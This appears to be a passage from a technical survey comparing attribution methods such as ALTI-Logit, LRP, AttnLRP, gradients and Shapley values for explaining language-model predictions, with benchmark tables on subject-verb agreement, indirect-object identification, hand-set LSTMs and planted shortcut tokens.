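| Wikipedia, four attractors | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The Wikipedia rows use the faulty first-subject labels, so their absolute values mean little. But ALTI-Logit also leads on the BLiMP agreement set, which doesn't have this fault, and the paper reports that it was the best method for subject-verb agreement on every model.

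ALTI-Logit's advantage over Logit is largest when the evidence is several tokens back. Logit does better when the evidence is a determiner one or two tokens before the predicted noun. That close to the prediction, a word's own vector probably still holds most of the relevant information, so tracing how earlier words were mixed into it only moves credit to them. Averaged over all nine BLiMP sets, ALTI-Logit scores 0.74 and Logit 0.73 on GPT-2 small, while on GPT-2 XL Logit is slightly ahead, at 0.72 against 0.70. These averages are all well above 0.63, the best older result on either model, which came from erasure. Gradient norm scores highest on the passive sentences, so the paper's claim that its methods align better "consistently" holds for the averages but not for every set.

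### How the decomposition methods differ

By 2025, ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP had each come first in an evaluation on Transformers, but Arras and colleagues noted that nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with the two LRP methods. All three divide up the logit but treat parts of the Transformer differently:

| Part of the model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | constant | constant | receive credit |
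| Divisor in normalisation | constant | constant | constant |
| Feed-forward blocks | not traced to input tokens | traced | traced |

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a vector within a stable range by dividing them by a measure of their spread. The spread depends on every number in the vector, so the division isn't linear. All three methods treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear and lets them split it exactly.

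ALTI-Logit does not trace what a feed-forward block adds at the final position back to individual tokens, so its token scores sum to the logit only when the feed-forward contributions are included. LRP and AttnLRP do trace credit through these blocks. They pass credit unchanged from the output of each nonlinear function to its input, and use the proportional rule at each weighted sum.

The two LRP methods treat attention differently. Suppose that at "cabinet", attention gives "keys" a weight of 0.8, and multiplying this weight by the information from "keys" adds 4 logits to "are". LRP treats the weight as a constant, as it does the gates of an LSTM, and assigns all 4 logits to the information from "keys". AttnLRP assigns 2 to that information and 2 to the weight. The model computed the weight by comparing a vector at "cabinet" with a vector at "keys", so AttnLRP can pass some of the weight's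 2 logits back to both words.

First, though, this credit has to pass through the softmax that turns the comparison scores into attention weights. AttnLRP uses gradient times input for this step:

$$R_{a_i} = a_i \left( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the comparison score for position i, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and each $R$ is the credit of the quantity in its subscript. Suppose "The" has the remaining weight of 0.2 and no credit. Comparison scores of 1.39 for "keys" and 0 for "The" would produce these weights. The score for "keys" then gets 1.39 · (2 − 0.8 · 2) ≈ 0.55 logits of credit, and the score for "The" gets 0. The total is not preserved, since about 1.45 of the 2 logits disappear. Arras and colleagues note that a softmax can give a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, so one can regard the missing credit as belonging to a built-in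 constant.

They also prove that both LRP methods are equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly altered network. In this form, LRP runs the model as usual but stops the gradient from passing through the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the ratio of each nonlinear function's output to its input. AttnLRP lets the gradient through the attention weights but halves it at each product. These methods require only small changes to a model's code, and their version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. LRP and plain gradient times input therefore differ only in what they hold constant, yet their results differ greatly.

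### A ranking that reverses

Arras and colleagues tested two models from each of three families. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on correct predictions:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
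| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

There is no ALTI-Logit result for BERT because the method would have needed a substantial redesign. BERT predicts hidden words, and it normalises its vectors at a different point in each block than the models ALTI-Logit was designed for.

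On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is the best of the three decomposition methods and AttnLRP is the worst, but on Llama AttnLRP is clearly the best. From GPT-2 small to the smaller Llama model, AttnLRP's mean reciprocal rank rises by 0.18 and ALTI-Logit's falls by 0.185. Input length can't explain these changes, because the chance score is only slightly lower on Llama. The changes are also too large to be sampling noise. A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error over about 26,000 sentences is at most about 0.003.

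AttnLRP also comes last of the three methods on both GPT-2 models and first on both Llama models when measured by top-two hit rate or relevance mass. The order of ALTI-Logit and LRP is less stable. On GPT-2, it depends on the score used. On Llama, ALTI-Logit has the higher reciprocal rank for the smaller model, and LRP has the higher one for the larger model.

The plain gradient is competitive on BERT and has the highest reciprocal rank of any method on BERT base. On GPT-2 it is clearly above chance but behind the decomposition methods. On Llama it is close to chance, and slightly below chance for the larger model. Someone who had tested it only on BERT would have had good reason to trust it, but its heatmaps for Llama would have been nearly useless.

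Model size has no consistent effect here either. ALTI-Logit scores higher on GPT-2 XL than on GPT-2 small, but lower on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one. The best score on BERT large is much lower than the best score on BERT base.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand why results differ so much between families with mostly similar components. The explanations below are conjectures, but the published figures help narrow them down.

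ALTI-Logit may do worse on Llama because it doesn't trace credit through the feed-forward blocks. If these blocks carry more of the information about grammatical number in Llama than in GPT-2, ALTI-Logit would miss more of that information. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LRP does trace credit through the feed-forward blocks and still scores even lower than ALTI-Logit on the smaller Llama model.

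Comparing LRP with AttnLRP is more informative because they differ only in their rules for products and softmax, so any gap between them must involve those rules. LRP leads by 0.07 and 0.10 on the two GPT-2 models, while AttnLRP leads by 0.07 and 0.06 on BERT and by 0.28 and 0.14 on Llama. In GPT-2, "keys" may affect the verb mainly through the information that attention copies from it, which LRP tracks. In Llama, the effect of "keys" on the attention weights may also matter, and only AttnLRP accounts for that effect. One could test this by changing "keys" to "key" while holding the attention weights fixed, and measuring how much of the usual effect on the verb remains in each model.

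The feed-forward blocks might also contribute to the gap. Llama's blocks multiply two signals, unlike those in GPT-2 and BERT, so a rule for products applies in more places. This would fit with AttnLRP's much larger lead on Llama than on BERT, but not with LRP's lead on GPT-2.

AttnLRP's softmax rule has a weakness that could affect some models more than others. In the earlier example, adding 10 to both comparison scores would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the score for "keys" would get 11.39 · 0.4 ≈ 4.6 logits of credit, and the score for "The" would get 10 · (0 − 0.2 · 2) = −4. The sum would still be about 0.55, but it would be divided completely differently between the words. If a model's token vectors share a large component that shifts all its comparison scores together, AttnLRP could produce large credits that have nothing to do with the prediction. It is an open question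 whether GPT-2 has larger shifts of this kind than Llama.

The reversal could also come partly from the start marker, which ALTI-Logit scores highly in the published Llama heatmaps and which the GPT-2 inputs don't have. Removing one token from the ranking can move the subject up by at most one place. On the smaller Llama model, the subject is in ALTI-Logit's top two 69% of the time. If the marker always ranked above it, removing the marker would put the subject first in those sentences and second at best in the rest. The mean reciprocal rank could then rise from 0.623 to at most

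$$0.69 + 0.31 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.845$$

This is above AttnLRP's 0.814, so the marker could in principle account for ALTI-Logit's entire deficit on this model.

The LRP results also suggest that another token often ranks above the subject. LRP's top-two hit rate is similar on GPT-2 small and the smaller Llama model, at 0.74 and 0.69, but its reciprocal rank is much lower on Llama. Together, these two scores imply that the subject ranks first in 50 to 67% of the sentences on GPT-2 small, but only 17 to 38% on Llama. The marker is an obvious candidate, but it can't explain why LRP beats AttnLRP on GPT-2, where there is no marker.

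The heatmaps are weak evidence. They show only the five sentences where the smaller Llama model had the largest difference between the two verb forms. In all five, the labelled subject comes directly before the verb, although every sentence in the set should have an attractor between the subject and the verb. The parser and the original annotations must therefore differ on these subjects, and the examples are unusually easy.

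Finally, Arras and colleagues had to adapt ALTI-Logit to Llama themselves, because Llama uses different versions of attention and normalisation. An imperfect adaptation would lower ALTI-Logit's scores only on Llama, and it wouldn't explain the changes in the other methods.

### What recurs and what depends on the model

Plain gradient times input showed weaknesses in every comparison. It did reasonably well on some of the small recurrent networks but always scored below LRP there, and it was near chance on GPT-2 in both studies that tested it. Averaging gradients helped on nearly every network where researchers tried it. Arras and colleagues left out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because both need settings, such as the amount of noise or the choice of blank input, that a user without labels can't tune. So their results don't show whether averaged gradients could match AttnLRP on Llama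 or ALTI-Logit on GPT-2.

Decomposition methods generally do well at finding the subject. On the recurrent networks, LRP was at or near the top. In the comparison of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, at least one decomposition method had a higher reciprocal rank than both gradient methods on every model except BERT base, where the plain gradient led by 0.013. But the best decomposition method depends on the model, and two decomposition methods can differ more from each other than one of them does from the plain gradient. On the smaller Llama model, for example, AttnLRP led LRP by 0.28, while LRP led the plain gradient by 0.17.

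Gradient norm is the least predictable method. Its results ranged from worse than chance to more than twice the chance rate on the small recurrent networks, and from near the best to chance level on Transformers. Erasure also seems to depend on the model. With a blank vector, it was among the best methods on the recurrent networks, but on GPT-2 small it was only slightly above chance for verbs with a distracting noun. The two studies used different scores and labels, so the model may not account for the whole drop.

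The newest models in these comparisons are the two from Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Abbasi and colleagues published a more recent comparison, but it uses RoBERTa, from 2019. They report that their method matches the labelled evidence better than ALTI and two related methods in almost every layer, as measured by the dot product. However, they scored each layer separately and left out ALTI's step for combining layers, so the result doesn't show how the complete methods compare. Since the best method changes between GPT-2 and Llama, these rankings may not hold for larger or newer models.

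## Whether the model uses the labelled token

When a benchmark gives a method credit for ranking "keys" first, it relies on the fourth premise, that the model took the verb's number from "keys". Without this premise, a high score shows only that the method is plausible.

### Plausibility or faithfulness

Poerner and colleagues defend the premise by pointing out that the task requires a network to work out which noun is the subject. They compare two openings, "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" and "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope". The first needs a singular verb because "telescope" is its subject, and the second needs a plural verb because "children" is. Both contain the same nouns in the same order and end in the same three words, so a network can't get both right from the words nearest the verb. If it identifies the subject, they argue,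 a good attribution should give that noun the highest score.

The argument works well for pairs like this one, but most Wikipedia sentences are easier. Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns, and it still made errors on just 4.2% of sentences, so high accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show how a network handled any particular sentence. Poerner and colleagues reject human annotation as a standard because a classifier may have learned to rely on a surname that no annotator would mark. That objection also applies to labelling the subject, because a network may have learned a cue to grammatical number that the label leaves out. They concede that "few" could be one such cue.

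Abbasi and colleagues claim that their test on BLiMP sentences measures both faithfulness and plausibility. They say that a single word in each sentence determines which form is acceptable, so they strongly expect that word to drive the model's prediction, and a person would pick the same word. But in one of their examples, "This government alarms itself", the verb "alarms" is also singular, so the model could rely on it instead. Even a strong expectation that the model uses a particular word doesn't show that it does.

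Ding and Koehn run much the same test and say it tests only plausibility. They measure faithfulness separately, without labels. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg, who list the paper by Poerner and colleagues among works that conflate the two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg object that labels express what people think a model should do. They add that a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a label for the correct answer is little help when the prediction is wrong.

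Ding and Koehn's description is safer, but the disagreement is more about a missing measurement than about wording. Agreement with the label is evidence of faithfulness only on sentences where the model uses the labelled token. Researchers can try to measure whether it does.

### Two arguments in a circle

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) uses attribution to test whether an LSTM language model matches verbs with their subjects or succeeds through accidental regularities in its training text. Hao applies LRP to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The subject's relevance is usually larger in absolute value than the other noun's when the model is right, and the two scores tend to be closer when it is wrong. Hao concludes that the model identifies subjects.

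Hao notes the contrast with Poerner and colleagues, who assume that the model behaves sensibly and use this to test the methods. Together, the two arguments are circular, because Poerner and colleagues assume that the model uses the subject and conclude that LRP works, while Hao assumes that LRP works and concludes that the model uses the subject. Both rely on LRP giving the subject a high score, which could also happen if LRP overrated certain nouns while the model used something else.

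Hao had some independent reason to trust LRP, since earlier work on toy tasks had favoured it over other methods. The study also goes further than a single overall score. It compares sentence types, using the templates of Marvin and Linzen. These are seven of the ten types:

| Sentence type | Example | Model chooses right verb | Subject gets highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
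| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| Subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% |
| Object relative clause | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The same without "that" | The officers the parents hate laugh | 57% | 20% |
| Short coordination | The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |
| Long coordination | The senator knows many different foreign languages and is | 81% | 23% |

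The two percentages correlate at 0.65 across all ten types, which Hao takes as a sign that finding the subject helps the model choose the verb. Much of that correlation comes from the two object relative types, where the model does worst. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published percentages is about 0.37.

The results for the short coordinations can support opposite conclusions. The model is almost always right, but LRP ranks the subject first in only a quarter of the sentences. According to Hao, the model reads the number from "smile", which agrees with "farmers" and must match the next verb. That strategy is sensible, and if Hao is right, LRP has revealed it. But a benchmark that labelled only "farmers" would count three quarters of these attributions as failures of LRP.

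The simple sentences are even harder to interpret. Only two words come before the verb, so a random ranking would put the subject first half the time, and LRP does so in 65% of sentences. In the rest, "The" outranks the only noun, although "The" has the same form in the singular and the plural. Hao finds that the determiner's relevance tends to offset the noun's. On average, their combined relevance is about 0.29 times the noun's, plus 0.64. Hao takes this to mean that the model uses determiners to adjust the strength of nouns, but it could equally be a side effect of how LRP divides credit between neighbouring words. More LRP scores can't show which explanation is right.

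*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* makes a similar argument for GPT-2 XL. According to ALTI-Logit, the labelled tokens add less to the logit difference when the model is wrong than when it is right, and the paper infers that these tokens are crucial to accurate predictions. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because ALTI-Logit splits up the difference between the right form's logit and the wrong form's, which is negative whenever the model is wrong. Some contributions must therefore be lower in those sentences, whichever words the model used.

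### The right verb and the wrong noun

A mismatch between an attribution and the label is as ambiguous as a match. One of Ding and Koehn's sentences contains "the fact that this happened" and ends with "and there was a recovery". The model correctly predicts a singular verb, but all three methods rank "recovery" above the subject, "fact".

Either the model took the singular from "recovery" and was right by luck, or it used "fact" and the methods are wrong. The agreement between the three methods is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because they all multiply a gradient by the input and could share a bias towards recent words.

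Ding and Koehn lean towards the first explanation. They say the case breaks a common assumption in such studies, that a model that predicts correctly must be using the grammatical cue. They suggest studying alternative cues in settings where researchers have already validated the attribution method. But a good score on subject labels can't provide that validation, because the score relies on that same assumption.

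One could test this directly by changing the end of the sentence to "there were recoveries" and checking whether the model's preference for a singular verb weakens, then restoring the ending and repeating the check with "fact" changed to "facts". If only the first change weakens the preference, the model was using the end of the sentence and the three methods were roughly right. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of "recovery" from that of "was", because both have to change for the sentence to stay grammatical.

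### Changing a noun's number

This kind of intervention can break the circle because it measures a word's effect on the output without using an attribution method. Suppose that a model gives these differences between the logits of "are" and "is":

| Prefix | "are" minus "is" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 3 | |
| The key to the cabinet | −2 | −5 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 3.5 | +0.5 |

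Making "keys" singular moves the difference by 5 and reverses the model's choice, while making "cabinet" plural moves it by only 0.5. The subject's number therefore matters far more than the attractor's here, and the label on "keys" is justified. If the figures were reversed, the sentence would have to be relabelled or left out. Running this check on every sentence would test whether the model uses the labelled token instead of assuming it, and would require one extra run of the model per noun.

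Changing a noun's number also avoids a common objection to tests that delete words. Poerner and colleagues point out that deletion produces broken sentences, and a model may respond to these oddly. With a number change, the new phrase, "The key to the cabinet", is as grammatical as the original.

On some test sets, the model's accuracy already contains this information. If a model answers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet", its choice must depend on the subject, since nothing else has changed. Suppose a set consists of such pairs, and the model is right on a share *a* of the plural versions and a share *b* of the singular ones. Then the share of pairs on which it is right both times is at least

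$$a + b - 1$$

Hao's model is right on 84% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase. If each of these sentences has a partner that differs only in the subject's number, the model's choice must change with that number in at least 68% of the pairs. For object relative clauses without "that", where accuracy is 57%, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 14%. The argument of Poerner and colleagues is therefore nearly a proof when the model is accurate and the sentences come in pairs, but their own Wikipedia sentences are not paired.

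A model that has been proven to use the subject may also use other words. The original templates in Hao's study are entirely in lower case. Hao capitalised the first letter of each sentence only to clean up the data, but accuracy rose from 65% to 84% on sentences with a prepositional phrase and from 68% to 87% on those with a subject relative clause. Hao suggests that because "The" appears almost only at the start of a sentence, the model can use it to identify the noun that follows as the subject.

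So a word with no grammatical number can have a large effect on the choice of verb, and some of the relevance that LRP gives to "The" may be justified. This effect can't explain the results on the simple sentences, though, because the model gets all of those right with or without the capital.

An intervention and an attribution may also give different numbers without either being wrong. Hao introduces LRP with the example of Alice, who has two part-time jobs and pays tax on her total income. LRP divides her after-tax income in proportion to what each job pays before tax. If the jobs pay 30,000 and 10,000 and she keeps 32,000, LRP assigns them 24,000 and 8,000. But if tax rates rise with income, she might keep 25,500 from the first job alone, so giving up the second would reduce her after-tax income by only 6,500. The figures differ because 8,000 is the second job's share of her after-tax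 income, while 6,500 is how much that income would fall without the job. Comparing how attributions and interventions rank the words is therefore safer than comparing their numbers.

### When either of two words is enough

Changing or masking one word at a time can fail when a sentence contains two cues to the same answer. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" show the plural. Suppose the logit of "have" exceeds that of "has" by 3. Masking either word alone leaves the difference at 3, because the other word is enough, but masking both reduces it to 0. Erasure then gives each word a score of 0, even though the model's preference for "have" depends on the two words together.

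Abbasi and colleagues raise the same problem with a film review, "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Removing only "mediocre" or only "bad" may leave the sentence just as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such problems to an assumption behind using heatmaps as explanations, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They don't endorse this assumption, which fails when two cues are interchangeable.

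Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a standard way to share out credit in such cases. Start with every word masked and reveal the words one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change that occurs when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. If "many" comes first, it gets 3 and "people" gets 0. If "people" comes first, the credits reverse. Each word's average is 1.5, and the two values add up to the full 3. In general, the value of word *i* among *n* words is

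$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the set of all the words, and v(S) is the logit difference when only the words in S are visible. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word *i*.

The result looks fair, but it hides how the words work together. The table compares three imaginary models that all have a difference of 3 when both words are visible and 0 when neither is:

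| The model needs | Only "many" visible | Only "people" visible | Erasure scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Both words | 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Neither in particular: their effects add up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Erasure can distinguish the three models and Shapley values can't, but in the first case erasure doesn't show that the words matter at all. The full set of masked results contains everything in the table, so for two suspected cues it is simplest to mask each alone, then both, and report all the results. Testing every combination of words soon becomes impractical, because a prefix of 11 tokens has 2,048 combinations and a sentence of 30 has more than a billion.

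If only "people" were labelled, whether the Shapley method passes would depend on how the program breaks ties, because the two words have equal Shapley values. Erasure scores both words 0, so any irrelevant word with a slightly positive score would outrank them, even though the scores of 0 accurately reflect the effect of removing either word alone.

### Agreement inside the network

Studies of models' internals partly support the premise. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) tested the same kind of LSTM that Hao later used on sentences like "The boys near the car greet". They found that the model relies strongly on the subject to predict plural verbs but not singular ones. In their account, the singular is a default learned in the network's fixed weights, and a plural subject overrides it. They found a similar default for masculine pronouns.

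If this is right, the subject is the right label for only half of the sentences. A model that chooses "greets" by default may prefer that verb just as strongly when the subject is blank as when the subject is "boy". A faithful erasure method then gives "boy" a score of 0, and it fails the test on a sentence that the model gets right.

However, the evidence for the default comes from contextual decomposition, so it is open to the same doubt as Hao's. To divide the output of each nonlinear step among its inputs, the method averages over all orders of adding them, as Shapley values do, and the order can greatly change each input's share. Suppose two inputs of 1 are added together and passed through tanh, which flattens out as its input grows. The output is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. The first input added gets 0.76, leaving only 0.20 for the second. Averaging over both orders gives each 0.48.

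An earlier version of the method inflated the share of the network's fixed terms, which hold the default, by always putting them first. Jumelet and colleagues discovered how much this mattered only after reviewers had read the paper. They then recomputed everything using all the orders and report that the numbers changed but the conclusions did not. However, when Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues later applied the method to other networks, they often found that plural subjects were scored as favouring the singular verb. This is hard to reconcile with plural subjects being the strong cue, unless the networks differ.

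Experiments that alter the network avoid this dependence on a method. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues switched off single units of an LSTM language model and measured its accuracy on agreement. They found that two units carried most of the information about number over long distances, and that these were partly controlled by other units that track sentence structure. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues changed the subject's number in prompts for GPT-2 and other Transformers and traced the effect to individual neurons. They found two mechanisms, depending on sentence structure. Both studies fit the view that accurate models carry number from the subject to the verb, but they also suggest that a label could be right for one sentence type and less so for another.

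Later work has looked for the relevant directions in a model's internal vectors instead of single units. In 2024, Marks and colleagues described agreement across a relative clause in terms of components that detect the subject's number and others that detect where the clause begins. CausalGym, a benchmark from the same year, scores methods for locating such directions by how much changing the located part alters the model's output. It uses this intervention in place of a label, but it tests methods that search inside the model, not methods that score input words.

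### The repeated name

The most detailed comparison between a label and a model's mechanism comes from a task other than agreement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

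*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task. Different prompts or stricter scoring probably explain the gap. Wang and colleagues compare only the two names, and a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block. The heads carry out roughly three steps:

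1. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads pass this on to the final position and steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, look back at the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, copied one head's activity from that run into the original, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. Because the three names are all different, this replacement removes the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the model uses. Replacing the head's activity with its average over ordinary sentences of this type would have kept that information.

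The label in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* marks only "Mary", the word that the name movers copy. It omits the second "John", which leads them to copy "Mary". If that "John" were replaced with "Anna", the sentence would no longer favour either name, so most of the 3.56 logits should disappear. By the standard used for the number changes above, the second "John" is therefore evidence too.

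This casts doubt on ALTI-Logit's perfect score on the task. The second "John" works mainly by changing the name movers' attention weights. ALTI-Logit treats those weights as constants, so it gives the word no credit for this effect. A method such as AttnLRP, which does pass credit through the attention weights, could score worse because it captures the effect and ranks the second "John" highly.

The circuit itself is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues say that it fails their most demanding tests, and they didn't study the feed-forward blocks in detail. They also found backup heads, which normally do little but take over the copying when the name movers are disabled. The "Many people" problem therefore also occurs inside the model, and even disabling a part may lead us to underestimate how much the model normally uses it.

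Agreement sentences also contain words that, like the second "John", affect the correct answer without being the labelled evidence. In the sentences about the telescope, replacing "said that" with "who broke" changes the correct verb from singular to plural while every noun stays the same. These words don't indicate number, but they determine which noun the verb must agree with. A model that handles both sentences correctly must respond to them, so a faithful attribution may score them highly, perhaps above the subject. A test that requires the subject to rank first among all the words would count that as an error. Ding and Koehn's test would not, because it only compares nouns of one number with nouns of the other.

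## Tests with a planted cause and tests without labels

Changing a noun's number shows whether a model uses the labelled token, but only in that sentence. Researchers have also tried two ways to avoid assuming that the model uses that token. One is to build or train a model so that they know in advance which token, called a planted cue, decides its output. The other is to drop the labels and compare an attribution with the model's own behaviour.

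### Networks with hand-set weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight of four small LSTMs by hand and so knew exactly how each one reaches its answer. The networks solve puzzles about strings of letters or brackets without error. Hao applied five attribution methods to them: erasure with a blank vector, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

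The simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It keeps one counter, which rises by a fixed amount for each "a" and falls by the same amount for each "b". A good attribution should give all the letters scores of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b". Gradient times input and integrated gradients did this. The plain gradient gave every letter a score of 0, because Hao summed the gradient's signed components and the two letters' opposite effects cancelled. Gradient norm, which drops the signs, would have given every letter the same positive score.

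LRP failed on strings such as "aabbb". It assigns credit in proportion to what each part adds to the count. The first four letters bring the counter back to zero, so the final "b" gets all the credit, although removing either of the other "b"s would change the count just as much.

Two more networks solve the same puzzle in different ways. They decide whether a string contains "a" followed at any distance by "b", or one of three similar pairs. One network counts letters and completed pairs. The other remembers only the latest letter and which of a few states it is in. To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score, recomputing the scores each time, until the string contained none of the pairs. The table shows the average share of the string removed, where lower is better:

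| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, blank vector | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient, components added with signs | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The two networks give the same answer for every string, yet integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on one and does no better than chance on the other. Knowing only a network's answers is therefore not enough to predict which result to expect.

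Erasure did best on the state network, but its scores there are still misleading. A blank input resets this network to its starting state, so the letters before the blank no longer affect the answer. In "acb", blanking the "c" also removes the effect of the "a", and the answer changes from yes to no. Erasure correctly measures the effect of the blank, but that effect includes the reset, so the "c" gets credit even though deleting it would leave "ab" and the answer would still be yes.

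Knowing everything about a network doesn't settle every question about how to assign credit to tokens. In "aacb", either "a" is enough to form a pair with "b". Hao expects a good heatmap to mark both, but erasure on the counting network gives each a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other. The same problem arose with "Many people have".

The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket. All the gradient methods gave every bracket a score of 0 because the hand-set weights push the network into a flat region, while LRP marked the matching bracket. Training probably produces such extreme weights less often. The right answer is certain in this kind of test, but the test is weak because the network is unlike any language model that people want to explain.

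### Training a model to depend on a token

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in ordinary models through their training data. They started with two collections of film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and one of Wikipedia comments, labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and labelled each copy according to those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. These copies made each collection 20% larger.

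The tests used three rules to link inserted tokens to labels. In the simplest, one inserted token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another particular token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two inserted tokens comes first. The data for the two-token rules also include some original texts with a single inserted token and an unchanged label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

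They then ran two checks that the model had learned the rule:

1. The model had to be almost perfect on new texts whose labels followed the rule. The lowest accuracy in any setting was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM.
2. A second model, trained only on the original data, had to do no better than chance on the same texts. It got 50%, so nothing else in the texts gave the label away.

Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the trained models still worked as normal classifiers in other respects. The checks don't rule out that a model followed the rule but also gave some weight to words like "dreadful", so Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the rule always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

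The score is the share of the planted tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking, counting as many places as there are planted tokens. The ranges below cover the three collections, and for two tokens also both rules:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
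| Gradient, average with signs | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients from a mask or unknown token | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME, the method that LIMSSE adapts, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the text with random words masked. The LIME figures here use 3,000 copies per text.

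The length of the gradient works almost perfectly for BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one of two planted tokens. Averaging the gradient's components with their signs, which gives the same ranking as Hao's sum, does badly on both models. So Hao's poor result for the gradient may reflect how the components were combined more than a weakness of gradients in general.

For BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline has exactly the same score as gradient times input in all nine settings, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This may be because BERT first rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling or halving the vector barely changes the output. The slope in the vector's own direction, which gradient times input measures, is then close to zero. Integrated gradients averages this slope as the vector shrinks towards zero, but the slope stays close to zero almost all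 the way, so averaging adds no information. This explanation is a conjecture, and it requires that Bastings and colleagues took their gradients before the rescaling step.

The planted tokens make the right answer much more certain than a grammatical label does, and the models are real. But the cue is an artificial, fixed symbol with no other meaning, whereas any plural noun can make a verb plural, but only if it is the subject. A method that succeeds with one planted token may not succeed with two, as happened with gradient times input on the LSTM. The results also come from a single training run for each setting.

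### Artificial languages and changed pronouns

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, planted a grammar instead of a token. They trained small LSTMs until the models could distinguish well-formed strings from slightly damaged ones without error. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In another, round and square brackets must match and nest correctly.

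The methods in this study score pairs of tokens because the relationship between two symbols matters. The test measures how high, on average, a symbol's correct partner ranks among all its possible partners. The result is 1 if the correct partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

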